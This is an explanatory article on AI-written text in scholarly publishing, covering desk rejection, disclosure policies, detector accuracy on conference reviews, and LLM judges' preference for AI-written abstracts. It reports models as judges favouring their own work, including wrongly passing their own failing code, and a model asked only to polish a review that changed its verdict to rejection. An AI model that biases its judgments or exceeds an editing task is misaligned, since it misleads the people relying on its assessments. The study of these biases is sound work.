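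Hard-to-read prose explains little of the link between AI text and rejection. Among equally readable papers submitted in the same quarter, an increase in the AI score from 0 to 1 was associated with a 27-percentage-point higher chance of rejection without review. But when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the AI score no longer made a statistically significant difference, while readability still did. The most likely explanation is that authors who rely heavily on AI tend to submit weaker papers, which are rejected for their weakness rather than for the AI text. Gartenberg and colleagues caution that they cannot tell from their data whether the weakness or the AI text leads to rejection.

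The results also suggest that AI has not removed the disadvantage of writing in a second language. Teams based entirely in non-English-speaking countries were 32 percentage points more likely to be rejected without review, and AI use did not narrow that gap. However, the country where someone works is only a rough guide to their English, and these papers may also differ in topic or methods.

### What AI-written reports change

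By early 2026, more than 30% of the reviews at Organization Science contained some AI text. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript, adjusting for each reviewer's usual habits. They measured attention to theory by counting words such as "mechanism" and "framework", and attention to data by counting words such as "sample" and "panel". AI-written reviews scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on attention to theory and 0.28 lower on attention to data.

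Word counts are a crude measure of what a reviewer cares about, but this result suggests that the feedback loop could operate through revisions, without involving scores. Journal authors revise their papers to satisfy reviewers, so if the reports focus on theory, authors will expand the theory section and may leave weak data as they are.

Gartenberg and colleagues found no clear sign that AI-written reviews affected decisions. In their most detailed model, replacing fully human reviews with fully AI-written ones raised the chance of rejection by 4.6 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from about −8 to +17, so a sizeable effect remains possible. They didn't test whether AI-assisted reviews treated AI-assisted papers differently from other papers, the comparison that matters most for the feedback loop.

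Editors may be offsetting the effect by ignoring poor reviews, as Gartenberg and colleagues suspect. That takes a lot of work, and the journal increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60.

As a result, the published papers that later authors will read and imitate contain much less AI text than the submissions. Nearly all articles in Organization Science score below 15%. In biomedicine, *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, by She, scanned articles from 13 major journals and found at least one AI-written passage in 12.4% of those from 2025, after almost none in 2021–2024. Less selective journals may publish more AI text. Gartenberg and colleagues traced the papers they had rejected and found that 1.9% of those scoring above 70% had appeared in another journal, against 0.8% of those scoring below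 15%. But the 1.9% is only about eight papers, none of them in a selective journal.

### Why polished prose has lost its value as a signal

The editorial's claim that writing has become worse rests largely on the Flesch Reading Ease score, a formula from the 1940s:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

At Organization Science, the average abstract's Flesch reading ease score was 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than five years before. The score falls as sentences get longer and words have more syllables. "We tested whether higher pay makes people work harder" has 9 words and 14 syllables and scores about 66, which is plain English. "We investigated whether increased compensation facilitates organizational productivity enhancement" also has 9 words, but 32 syllables, and scores about −103. The formula doesn't measure whether an argument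 makes sense, and AI text did better on some other measures, with less passive voice, less hedging and more specific language. So the safest reading is that abstracts have become denser.

Kusumegi and colleagues negated the score from the same formula and called it "writing complexity". In their data, complexity was a good sign in papers without traces of AI and a bad sign in papers with them.

They inferred AI use from word frequencies, much as Liang and colleagues did for reviews, using pre-2023 abstracts rewritten by GPT-3.5 as the AI text. The preprints came from bioRxiv, arXiv (which covers mathematics, physics and computer science, among other fields) and SSRN (social science). They counted an author as an adopter from the first preprint whose estimated share of AI text passed a threshold. Adopters went on to post 36.2% more preprints on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on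 SSRN than similar authors who had not adopted AI.

These estimates may overstate the increases. This definition always dates adoption to a month when the author posted something, and prolific authors have more chances to be flagged. On the other hand, the detector misses authors who edit the model's text heavily, and some of them will be in the comparison group.

Kusumegi and colleagues measured quality by whether preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed venue by June 2024. The reversal also appeared in the review scores of 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, and it held for promotional language.

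The likely reason is that polishing a paper used to take a lot of work. Suppose authors will spend up to ten days polishing a paper to get it accepted. Polishing takes five days for an author who has thought the research through, but twenty for one who is still confused about it. Only the first author will do it, so an editor can take polished prose as a sign of careful research. If a language model can polish either paper in an hour, both authors will use it, and the editor can no longer tell from the prose which author thought the research through.

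This explains why the link between polish and quality would disappear. The link would become negative only if researchers with weak papers also had models write more of the text. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest that some may do so hoping that good prose will make up for weak research, while others may accept a model's text without thinking it through. Since models write densely unless prompted otherwise, the densest papers would then often be those whose authors did the least work on them.

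The ICLR result is mild evidence against a strong feedback loop. At least 15.8% of that year's reviews were AI-assisted, yet AI-assisted papers with denser prose received lower scores. However, the scores come from different papers, and the ones with denser prose may have had worse science, so a model's rewording could still have raised any particular paper's score.

As AI makes polished writing easier to produce, editors will be less able to use it as a sign of a manuscript's quality. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may rely instead on the reputations of authors and their institutions. That would hurt newcomers and second-language writers, whom AI polishing was supposed to help.

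### What journals ask for and what they get

If editors can no longer tell from a manuscript's prose how much work went into it, they could ask the authors, as most journals do. Elsevier, one of the largest scientific publishers, requires authors to state which AI tool they used, for what purpose and with how much oversight, according to its *Generative AI policies for journals*. The statement goes into a separate section of the manuscript and appears in the published article. Authors needn't declare basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation, but they must declare substantive changes to sentence structure. A student who has a model reword a paper would therefore have to say so at an Elsevier journal, whereas ICLR only recommends disclosure.

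Elsevier's reviewers may use AI to improve the language and structure of a report or to help search the literature, but only with a private tool that doesn't keep or learn from what they enter. They must name the tool and the purpose, and must not upload the manuscript. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has similar rules. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, the ICMJE asks authors, reviewers and editors to disclose which tool they used and why.

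Journals agree much less about what authors may do. *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* covers 84 journals with AI rules. Of these, 79 require disclosure, but 22 allow AI-generated content and 38 prohibit it. At the journals that prohibit it, an author who discloses that a model drafted a paragraph would be admitting to a violation. Neurology journals are more permissive. According to *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals*, 96 of 97 require disclosure and 77 allow AI-generated content.

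Very few authors disclose that they used AI to help write a paper. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had an AI policy in January 2025, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure. They then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or 0.1%, disclosed AI help with writing. The rate rose to 0.43% in early 2025, but they estimate that AI text was still about 40 times as common as disclosure.

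The true disclosure rate is probably higher, because He and Bu counted only statements in the methods and acknowledgments sections. Elsevier asks for a separate section, and some other journals collect the information in the cover letter or submission system. Other counts are higher but still low. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found a statement in 51 of 2,046 empirical articles (2.5%). According to HighWire Press' *AI and Peer Review*, the share of authors declaring AI use in 82,829 manuscripts submitted to 13 medical journals in the JAMA Network rose from 1.6% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2025.

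He and Bu also estimated the AI share from the word frequencies of 5.2 million papers, and it grew about equally fast in journals with and without a policy. Most of the policies allow AI and only ask authors to mention it, so it is a little unfair to call this a failure to "curb" AI use. The disclosure figures are more damaging. Two-thirds of the papers with a disclosure came from journals with a policy, which is roughly what one would expect if policies had no effect on disclosure, since about 70% of the journals had one. But the sample is tiny, and some policies may have been too new to affect papers already in print.

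### Why authors keep quiet

Some authors don't know the rules or can't tell whether they apply. In *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, editors of health professions education journals said they expected authors to name the tool, describe the task and take responsibility for the text, but often found this information missing or in the wrong place. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, notes that many journals require disclosure when AI helps to "revise, or edit" a text but not when it checks the grammar. A chatbot asked to correct the English can easily both check the grammar and revise the text.

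Other authors fear the consequences of disclosure. Journals rarely say how they will use a disclosure, so authors may worry that admitting AI helped will lower a well-written paper's score, as Matsubara points out. According to He and Bu, authors also fear that readers will doubt the originality of the work.

The rejections at AACR and Organization Science don't show whether disclosure actually lowers scores, because they concern AI text that a detector found, not AI use that authors declared. One ICLR review dealt mainly with Konstantin Grotov's disclosed AI use. It shows that a reviewer can hold such use against an author, but it is only one case. A fair test would give reviewers the same manuscript with and without a disclosure statement.

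The belief that disclosing AI use lowers a paper's chance of acceptance is enough to keep authors from disclosing it, even if the belief is false. Suppose an author who has used AI expects a 25% chance of acceptance without a disclosure and 20% with one. If the journal discovers undisclosed AI use with probability q and rejects those papers, staying silent gives a (1 − q) × 25% chance of acceptance. Disclosure is the better choice only if the journal catches more than one in five silent authors (q > 20%). Few journals could do that, because a detector's result alone is weak grounds for an accusation and good evidence is rare.

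A rule like this penalizes authors who disclose. If 40 of 100 submissions are AI-assisted and only 10 say so, reviewers who dislike AI will mark down those 10 and leave the other 30 alone. Authors who see this happen have a reason not to disclose next time. Reviewers may also assume that the 90 papers without a statement are free of AI text, and they will be wrong about a third of them. Reviewers who want to discount AI polish won't know which of those papers have it.

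A journal could make disclosure routine by asking every author the same questions about AI use, printing the answers in every article, including "none", and saying in advance how editors will use them. This would help authors who are confused or who worry about standing out. It wouldn't help if reviewers still mark down everyone who reports using AI.

Journals could also hide authors' answers about AI use from reviewers. They could collect the answers in the submission system, as a few journals already do, and print them only after acceptance, so that readers still learn how the authors wrote the paper. The answers would have to be hidden from editors too, because at AACR and Organization Science, papers with AI text fared worse before they reached reviewers. But then nobody would know to check an AI-assisted analysis with extra care.

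Aldawsari (2026), in *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, objects to yes-or-no disclosure statements because they treat light language help like AI involvement in interpreting data. He proposes disclosure in proportion to the risk. Authors would have less to fear from admitting that a model had corrected their English, and editors could concentrate on uses that might make the results wrong. But rewording would probably count as low-risk and need little or no disclosure, as at ICLR. That is reasonable for protecting the results, but journals would have no record of rewording, which is the use that matters most if reviewers' models prefer AI prose.

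## Testing detectors on 50,156 conference reviews

Since few authors and reviewers disclose their use of AI, editors and conference chairs who want to enforce their rules often use detectors. A detector can be accurate enough to estimate how much text is AI-generated but still make too many mistakes to be used to accuse individuals. If it wrongly flags 75 of a conference's 75,000 reviews, those errors raise the estimated share of AI reviews by only a tenth of a percentage point. But the people who wrote those reviews could have their own papers rejected as a penalty.

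### How a detector classifies text

Most commercial detectors are neural networks trained on examples. Ronacher explains in *Interpreting Pangram* (2026) that, to train its detector, Pangram starts with texts that people certainly wrote. A language model then writes a new text on the same topic as each of them and also edits parts of the originals. Because the human and AI texts cover the same topics, the network has to learn differences in how they are written.

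*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) breaks such a classification into steps. Its detector looks for features that people can name, such as first-person pronouns that refer to the reviewer, and adds up a weight for each. In one human-written review from ICLR 2020, the features typical of AI text added 0.42 and those typical of human text subtracted 4.02. With a fixed starting value of −0.51, the total was −4.11. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts a total z into a probability, in this case a 2% chance that the text is AI-written.

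Some free detectors work without this training. Language models tend to write more predictably than people, so these detectors measure how easily a model could have predicted the words of a text and flag the text if its score passes a chosen threshold.

Other detectors grade the degree of AI editing. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) describe one of these, *EditLens*, which Pangram now uses. They had models edit human texts and measured how similar each result was to its original. After checking this measure against the judgments of human annotators, they trained EditLens to predict it from the edited text alone. For example, the training data might include the original "The baselines are old" and the edited version "The baseline comparisons rely on outdated methods". A conference running the detector has only the second sentence, so the grade is a guess about how much it differs from the missing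 original.

One version of EditLens classifies text as human if it scores below 0.16, AI-edited if it scores from 0.16 to 0.63, and AI-generated if it scores higher. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports these thresholds and finds that AI-edited text is harder to recognize by style than AI-generated text. Some words still help identify it. For example, "notably" is 27.1 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text.

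A single grade also combines how much of the text a model changed with how heavy the changes were. A review with one AI-written paragraph can get the same grade as one with light edits throughout, although most conferences would object only to the first. *MixDetect* (2026) tries to separate the amount of text changed from the degree of change by scoring every word.

### Five detectors on the same reviews

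Many conferences let reviewers use a model to polish a review but not to write it. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tests whether detectors can distinguish polished reviews from model-written ones. It uses 3,499 reviews of 1,086 papers from four conferences, all from 2017 or earlier and therefore certainly written by humans, and another 44,657 reviews of the same papers that models wrote or polished. The remaining 2,000 of the 50,156 reviews belong to a separate test.

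The models got different amounts of human help. Some received only the paper and the conference's reviewing guidelines, and some also got general advice on good reviewing. Others received key points from a human review and expanded them, on average from 163 words to 679. For polishing, a model received a finished human review without the paper and had to improve its grammar, flow and clarity while preserving its content. Saha and colleagues discarded polished versions more than 1.25 times as long as the original.

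The table shows how often each detector labelled a review as AI-generated. The AI-written and polished reviews come from the harder part of the data, which was produced with five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and at least four prompts for each kind of review. Pangram and GPTZero can also label a review "mixed", which the table does not count as AI-generated.

| Detector | Paper and guidelines only | With reviewing advice | Reviewer's points expanded | Human review, polished | Human review |
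|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 97.0% | 99.3% | 92.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| GPTZero | 96.0% | 95.8% | 89.4% | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1% | 68.2% | 63.1% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| LogLikelihood | 46.0% | 40.9% | 30.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Binoculars | 21.6% | 22.3% | 14.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The three free detectors at the bottom did badly partly because Saha and colleagues set their thresholds to flag no human reviews in a separate calibration set. *Gen-Review* (2025) reports that Binoculars caught all of its AI-written reviews at a threshold that allows 1% false positives. At Saha and colleagues' stricter threshold, Binoculars caught only about half of the AI-written reviews, even in the easier part of the data.

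Pangram flagged none of the 3,499 human reviews, but its true false positive rate may not be zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in that many reviews is (1 − p)^3499, which stays above 5% for any p below about 0.086%. At a rate of 0.086%, Pangram would wrongly flag about 51 of 60,000 human reviews at a conference. The old reviews are also public, so Pangram may have trained on some of them, which would make its measured error rate too low.

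### What happens to polished reviews

Pangram flagged about one in 32 polished reviews as AI-generated, although the rules allow the kind of polishing these reviews simulated. The rate was 0.5% for reviews polished with GPT-5, 5.3% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.5% with Qwen 3, so two equally honest reviewers could face a tenfold difference in risk because they use different chatbots.

These figures assume careful polishing. If a reviewer attaches the paper, doesn't tell the model to preserve the content or sets a generous word limit, the model often adds new points. Pangram classed around 20% of such reviews as AI-generated. In one example from Saha and colleagues, the reviewer calls the results good, asks a question about training and suggests an application in the excerpt from the human review. The "polished" version recommends rejection and asks for more experiments. It is hard to call a flag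 on that review a false positive, even if the reviewer only wanted better English. This matters more for the feedback loop than the detector's error, because the model changed the assessment of the paper when it was supposed to fix only the wording.

Lighter editing tools were less likely to make human reviews look AI-written. Saha and colleagues accepted every suggestion that Grammarly, a writing checker, made for 100 human-written reviews, and Pangram labelled 89 of the edited reviews human and 11 mixed.

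Several attempts to solve the polishing problem have at best reduced it. Saha and colleagues trained their own classifier on the reviews and cut its error on polished ones to 1.4%, but the error rose to 11.5% on reviews by Qwen 3 when they left that model out of the training. Conferences can't know which models their reviewers will use next year. The newer detectors that *SnapJudge* (2026) tested on the same data flagged no human reviews but often labelled polished ones as AI.

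*Sem-Detect* (2026) takes a more promising approach by also comparing the reviews' claims. AI-generated reviews of the same paper tend to make the same points, while human reviews differ more, even after a model has reworded them. Comparing claims therefore comes closer to identifying who judged the paper. However, the error rate on reworded human reviews, "fewer than 3.5%", is about the same as Pangram's.

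### How many accusations would be wrong

Pangram's count for ICLR 2026 implies roughly 75,000 reviews, of which people wrote 60,000 and models wrote 15,000. A false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 60 wrong accusations, and 0.5% would produce about 300. Pangram claims much lower rates. Emi gives 1 in 10,000, and Ronacher quotes a newer figure of 0.0041%, which would produce two or three wrong accusations.

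Suppose that 20,000 of the 60,000 reviewers had a model polish their text carefully. At an error rate of 3.1%, Pangram would wrongly flag 620 of them, compared with 4 of the other 40,000 at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Almost all the false accusations would fall on people who used AI as the rules permit. The error rate for purely human text is therefore a poor measure of the risk under a rule that allows polishing.

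The share of accusations that are wrong also depends on how many reviewers really break the rules. Write π for the true share of AI-generated reviews, f for the false positive rate and c for the share of AI reviews that the detector catches. Then

wrong share = f(1 − π) / [f(1 − π) + cπ]

With 75,000 reviews and c = 97%, this gives:

| True AI share | Wrong accusations at f = 0.1% | Wrong share | Wrong accusations at f = 0.5% | Wrong share |
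|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 0.4% | 300 | 2% |
| 5% | 71 | 2% | 356 | 9% |
| 1% | 74 | 9% | 371 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 75 | 51% | 375 | 84% |

The number of wrong accusations hardly changes from row to row, but the number of correct ones falls sharply. So if a rule works and most offenders stop, a flag becomes weaker evidence that someone broke the rule. A conference that still justifies its penalties with last year's figures will overestimate how often its accusations are correct.

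### Independent tests and second-language writers

Companies' claims about their own detectors deserve some suspicion. In 2024, Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania and his team compared many detectors on a common benchmark. They found many of the makers' claims "too good to be true", according to Axios's *Teachers still can't trust AI text checkers* (2024).

The best commercial tools have done better in later tests. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), by two University of Chicago economists who declare no conflict of interest, found near-zero rates of both kinds of error for Pangram. Of the four detectors tested, only Pangram kept false positives at or below 0.5% without missing much AI text. Jabarian and Imas call that limit stringent, but a 0.5% rate produces the 300 wrong accusations in the example above. An open-source detector in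 the same test mislabelled 30% to 69% of human texts, according to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*.

In several tests from 2026, Pangram flagged little or no human text as AI-written. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts, and neither flagged any. In Reagle's *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, Pangram flagged none of 278 student answers written before ChatGPT. In a test by the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, Pangram recognized the human texts, while some other tools got every one wrong, as The Decoder reports in *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*. But samples of a few hundred are too small to distinguish a false positive rate of 0.01% from one of 0.5%. In the largest test, reported in *The uneven rise of AI-generated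 web content* (2026), Pangram flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from an early control period, or 0.01%. Web pages aren't reviews, but this rate matches Pangram's own figure.

Pangram does less well at recognizing text of mixed origin. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer combined human and AI writing in dozens of trials, and Pangram always returned either 100% human or 100% AI. Saha and colleagues found much the same when they tested reviews that models had expanded from a human reviewer's points. Pangram labelled only 5.8% of them mixed.

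Detectors in 2023 flagged non-native writers more often, and *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* cites research from that year that raised concerns about equity. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, later looked for the same bias in 7,462 applications to an American master's program. GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from the three years before ChatGPT, and its false positive rate was no higher for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test.

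So the leading detectors seem to have largely lost their old bias against unaided second-language prose, but Pangram still flags some translated reviews. Saha and colleagues translated human reviews into German, Chinese or Japanese and back into English, using a different program in each direction. Pangram then classed at least 1% as fully AI-generated, and 4.5% for one combination of language and programs. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that Pangram lists AI translations as outside the scope of its version 4.1. A reviewer who writes in Chinese and translates the review with software therefore runs a risk that a native English speaker doesn't. In Tech & Learning's *Some AI Detection Tools Work Well, Others Fail, Says New Research*, Jabarian, a native French speaker who uses AI to correct his grammar, says he should "absolutely not" be punished for that.

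### Counting, checking and punishing

A detector too inaccurate to use against an individual can still estimate the share of AI text in a collection if its error rates are known. The open detector in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* wrongly flagged 1,593 of the 20,100 control pages, or 7.9%. If it now flagged 20% of pages and caught 80% of AI text, the same calculation as for word frequencies would give a true share of (20 − 7.9)/(80 − 7.9), or about 17%.

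Totals are less reliable when they depend on separating "edited" reviews from "generated" ones. Saha and colleagues warn that the 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews that Pangram flagged as generated probably include some with a lot of human input. Careful polishing can't explain many of these flags. Even if models had carefully polished all 75,800 reviews, a 3.1% error rate would produce only about 2,350 flags. Reviews that models expanded from reviewers' notes or polished carelessly could explain more.

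At ICML 2026, Pangram's count also differed from what reviewers reported. Where the rules banned LLMs, Pangram classed 52.2% of reviews as human-written, while 77.5% of survey respondents under that ban said they hadn't used an LLM (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). Pangram rarely flags unaided text, so underreporting is a likelier cause than detector error. Grammar checkers, which were tolerated under the ban, may account for some of the difference.

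The error rates also support using a flag to prompt an area chair to look more closely at a review, as ICLR did when two detectors agreed. If Pangram's and GPTZero's errors on polished reviews were independent, both would flag only 3.1% × 3.4%, or about 0.1%, of them. The real figure is probably higher because both detectors respond to the same model's wording. A false flag takes only a few minutes of the area chair's time, provided that they judge the review on its content and not on the flag.

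Punishing a reviewer on a detector's result alone is hard to justify under a rule that allows AI polishing. A complete ban is easier to enforce, because fully human reviews are rarely flagged and polished ones are violations too. But Pangram labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews as human, so most reviewers who broke a ban by polishing would go undetected. Penalties need other evidence, such as invented references or the marks that ICML hid in its PDFs.

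Whole papers give a detector more text to assess. NeurIPS desk-rejected 178 position papers in 2026, 18.4% of the track, largely because Pangram had flagged a high proportion of their passages. If a paper had 20 passages, each with a 3.1% chance of a false flag after polishing, and the errors were independent, the chance that more than half would be flagged would be less than one in 100 billion. But one author's style runs through the whole paper, so if it misleads the detector on one passage, it may mislead it on others. Saha and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about whole papers from their rate. They note that NeurIPS also checked authors' declarations and submission patterns.

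## Asking models to choose between human and AI abstracts

A detector can show that a model probably wrote a review, but not whether the model prefers AI-written papers. The best-known evidence of such a preference comes from outside peer review. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) made models choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The items were 109 products, 250 films and 100 scientific papers.

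For each paper, Laurito and colleagues gave a model the full text without the abstract and had it write a new abstract. They told it to match the length of the original, because otherwise its abstracts came out two to three times as long. They then showed both abstracts to the same model or another one, as if they came from different papers, and required it to pick exactly one for a literature review. They used five models both to write and to choose: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B.

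Models often favour a text because of its position, so every pair appeared twice, with the order swapped. With the abstracts, Qwen picked the first text 40% of the time and Llama 58%, with the other models in between. Swapping keeps the order from helping either author, but it can hide a preference. Suppose a model picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks the AI text in 90% of the remaining cases. The model then picks the AI text only 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of the time.

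Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed the study's records, including 27 runs across the three kinds of item that recorded which position the model chose. In the median run, the order of the options decided the choice for 40% of the items. Żatuchin also found that only 93 of the 100 papers appear in the runs.

### How often models and people chose the AI abstract

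*AI-AI Bias* (2024), an earlier version of the study by Laurito, Davis and colleagues, lists the rates for eight models, some older than those in the published version. The last two rows give the published averages.

| Who chose | Chose GPT-4's abstract over the human one | Chose GPT-3.5's abstract over the human one |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 82% | 67% |
| Llama 3 70B | 82% | 54% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 79% | 64% |
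| GPT-4 | 77% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73% | 55% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 71% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 | 70% | 52% |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 52% | 50% |
| People (2024) | 60% | 46% |
| Models (2025) | 78% | 60% |
| People (2025) | 61% | 49% |

The 78% figure applies only to GPT-4's abstracts. Żatuchin's averages over all 25 combinations of writer and chooser imply that models chose the abstracts by Llama, Mixtral and Qwen about 56% of the time.

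The comparison with people is meant to distinguish a bias toward AI text from a preference for better writing. Models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time and people chose them 36% of the time, a difference of 53 percentage points. For papers, the difference was 17 points.

The human side of that gap comes from only 13 research assistants, whom Laurito and colleagues recruited through an online job board. Six of them judged each kind of item, without knowing which texts a model had written. They could answer "no preference", while the models had to choose. In the 2024 version, the assistants chose GPT-4's abstract 167 times and the human one 88 times, and had no preference 24 times. The 60% in the table includes those 24 answers in the total. Without them, the assistants chose the AI abstract 65% of the time. If Laurito and colleagues calculated the published 61% in the same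 way, leaving out the "no preference" answers would make the gap smaller than 17 points.

The 2024 version called the result for papers inconclusive, because models might simply write better abstracts than people do. The published version treats the gap as evidence of bias, though it describes the human test as preliminary. The earlier interpretation seems safer for papers, since people liked GPT-4's abstracts too.

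### Recognition, predictability or clarity

A model might favour AI text because it recognizes its own writing, because it finds the text predictable, or because the text is clearer. To benefit, an author would have to guess which model a reviewer uses if models favoured only their own writing, but could use any popular model if they favoured predictable text.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng popularized the idea that models recognize and favour their own text. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles and then judge the summaries. The models tended to prefer their own, and GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own text better, self-preference grew along with recognition.

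However, a model can also seem to favour itself because it is bad at judging. If a maths problem is too hard for a model, it may choose at random between its own wrong answer and a correct one, and so pick its own half the time. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore measured how often the same judge picked a wrong answer by a different model. Only 10.4% of the self-preference exceeded this baseline. When they repeated the news experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than those of other models. But on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5 72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 19 points.

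Żatuchin looked for self-preference in the choices between abstracts. Some models write abstracts that all the others like, and some choose AI text more readily whoever wrote it, so the analysis has to allow for both:

y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ[i = j] + e_ij

Here y_ij is how often model j chose model i's abstract over the human one, μ is a constant, a_i is how appealing model i's abstracts are, b_j is how much model j favors AI text in general, and e_ij is noise. The bracket equals 1 when a model judges its own abstract and 0 otherwise, so γ is the extra preference for its own text. Because each of the five models judged every model's abstracts, the best estimate of γ is the average for a model's own abstracts minus the average for other models' abstracts. That is 60.5% − 61.5%, or −1 percentage point, with a margin of error from −4.6 to +2.7.

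The models shared a preference for AI abstracts but didn't favour their own. The data would probably have revealed a five-point bonus for a model's own abstracts, but not a two-point bonus. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and says the answer is relevant to its business, but the data are public, so anyone can check the calculation.

Newer models differ in whether they favour their own writing. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 20 models chose between answers that two other models had scored as equally good. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had no significant preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat consistently picked its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with 43% for a given answer when neither was its own. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures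 were 19% and 42%.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections of story elements instead of model-written prose. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each picked 20 of 200 ready-made elements and then scored their own and one another's selections. Seven gave their own selections higher scores on average. But the effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the judges' leniency, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

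Labels still affected the scores models gave. Models scored a selection about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt called it "your own" than when the prompt attributed it to "another language model", whether or not the label was true. Papers don't normally carry such labels, but an author's disclosure of having used the same model as the reviewer might have a similar effect.

Two studies do find that models favour their own work. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, report that models prefer résumés they wrote to those by people or other models, even when the content is equally good. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models judge code whose correctness a program could check. When models identified code as their own, they wrongly passed its failures 1.88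 times as often as failures by unrelated models. When they didn't identify their own code, the ratio was 0.72. Recognising their code may have made the models more lenient, but they may also be more likely to claim code as their own when it looks correct to them.

Predictability could explain why many models prefer AI text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. After "Our method outperforms existing", it might give "baselines" a probability of 1 in 4 and "tricks" 1 in 1,000. A text's *perplexity* measures how unpredictable the whole text is to a model. If every word had a probability of 1 in 4, the perplexity would be 4. AI text tends to have low perplexity even for models that didn't write it. Żatuchin cites a 2024 study by Wataoka and colleagues in which models acting as judges gave higher scores to low-perplexity text, whoever had written it.

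But predictability is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which studies how models compare answers in different languages, found correlations of only −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference, so perplexity accounts for at most 16% of the variation. Pombal and colleagues found that models still favoured their own code among the most predictable outputs. Other features of style probably matter too. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that style influences self-preference, and Żatuchin reports that rewriting both answers in one style cut self-preference by a third to a half.

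Some evidence also suggests that people find AI abstracts clearer. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Majumder and Lee, 2025), authors revised abstracts without knowing who had written them. They changed the AI abstracts less than the human ones, often because they found the AI ones more readable. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of readers preferred an abstract that a model had edited, while purely human and purely AI-written abstracts were each preferred by 27–28%. This is stronger support for AI editing than for abstracts that models write from scratch, like those in Laurito and colleagues' experiment. Readers can also find a text more readable without understanding it better, and abstracts at Organization Science became denser as AI text spread.

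On balance, a shared preference for AI style explains the results of the abstract experiment better than recognition does. People seem to share part of that preference, and predictability explains some of the rest. A shared preference would make the feedback loop worse than if each model favoured only its own writing, because authors could benefit without knowing which model a reviewer uses, and averaging reviews by different models wouldn't cancel the bias.

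### From choosing an abstract to scoring a paper

A tiny advantage can produce a 78% preference in a forced choice, because both abstracts describe the same paper and the model has little besides the wording to compare. The 78% figure therefore doesn't show that the preference would overwhelm peer review.

Suppose AI wording adds a bonus of b points to a model's impression of a text on a ten-point scale. Everything else that separates the two texts, including chance, averages out to zero and follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. The AI text then wins with probability Φ(b/s), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Since Φ(0.77) is about 78%, the result tells us that b is about 0.77 × s. But Laurito and colleagues recorded choices, not scores, so s is unknown. These are some possibilities:

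| Other differences between the texts (s) | Bonus that would produce 78% | How often a bonus of 0.1 would win |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 points | 0.1 points | 78% |
| 0.5 points | 0.4 points | 58% |
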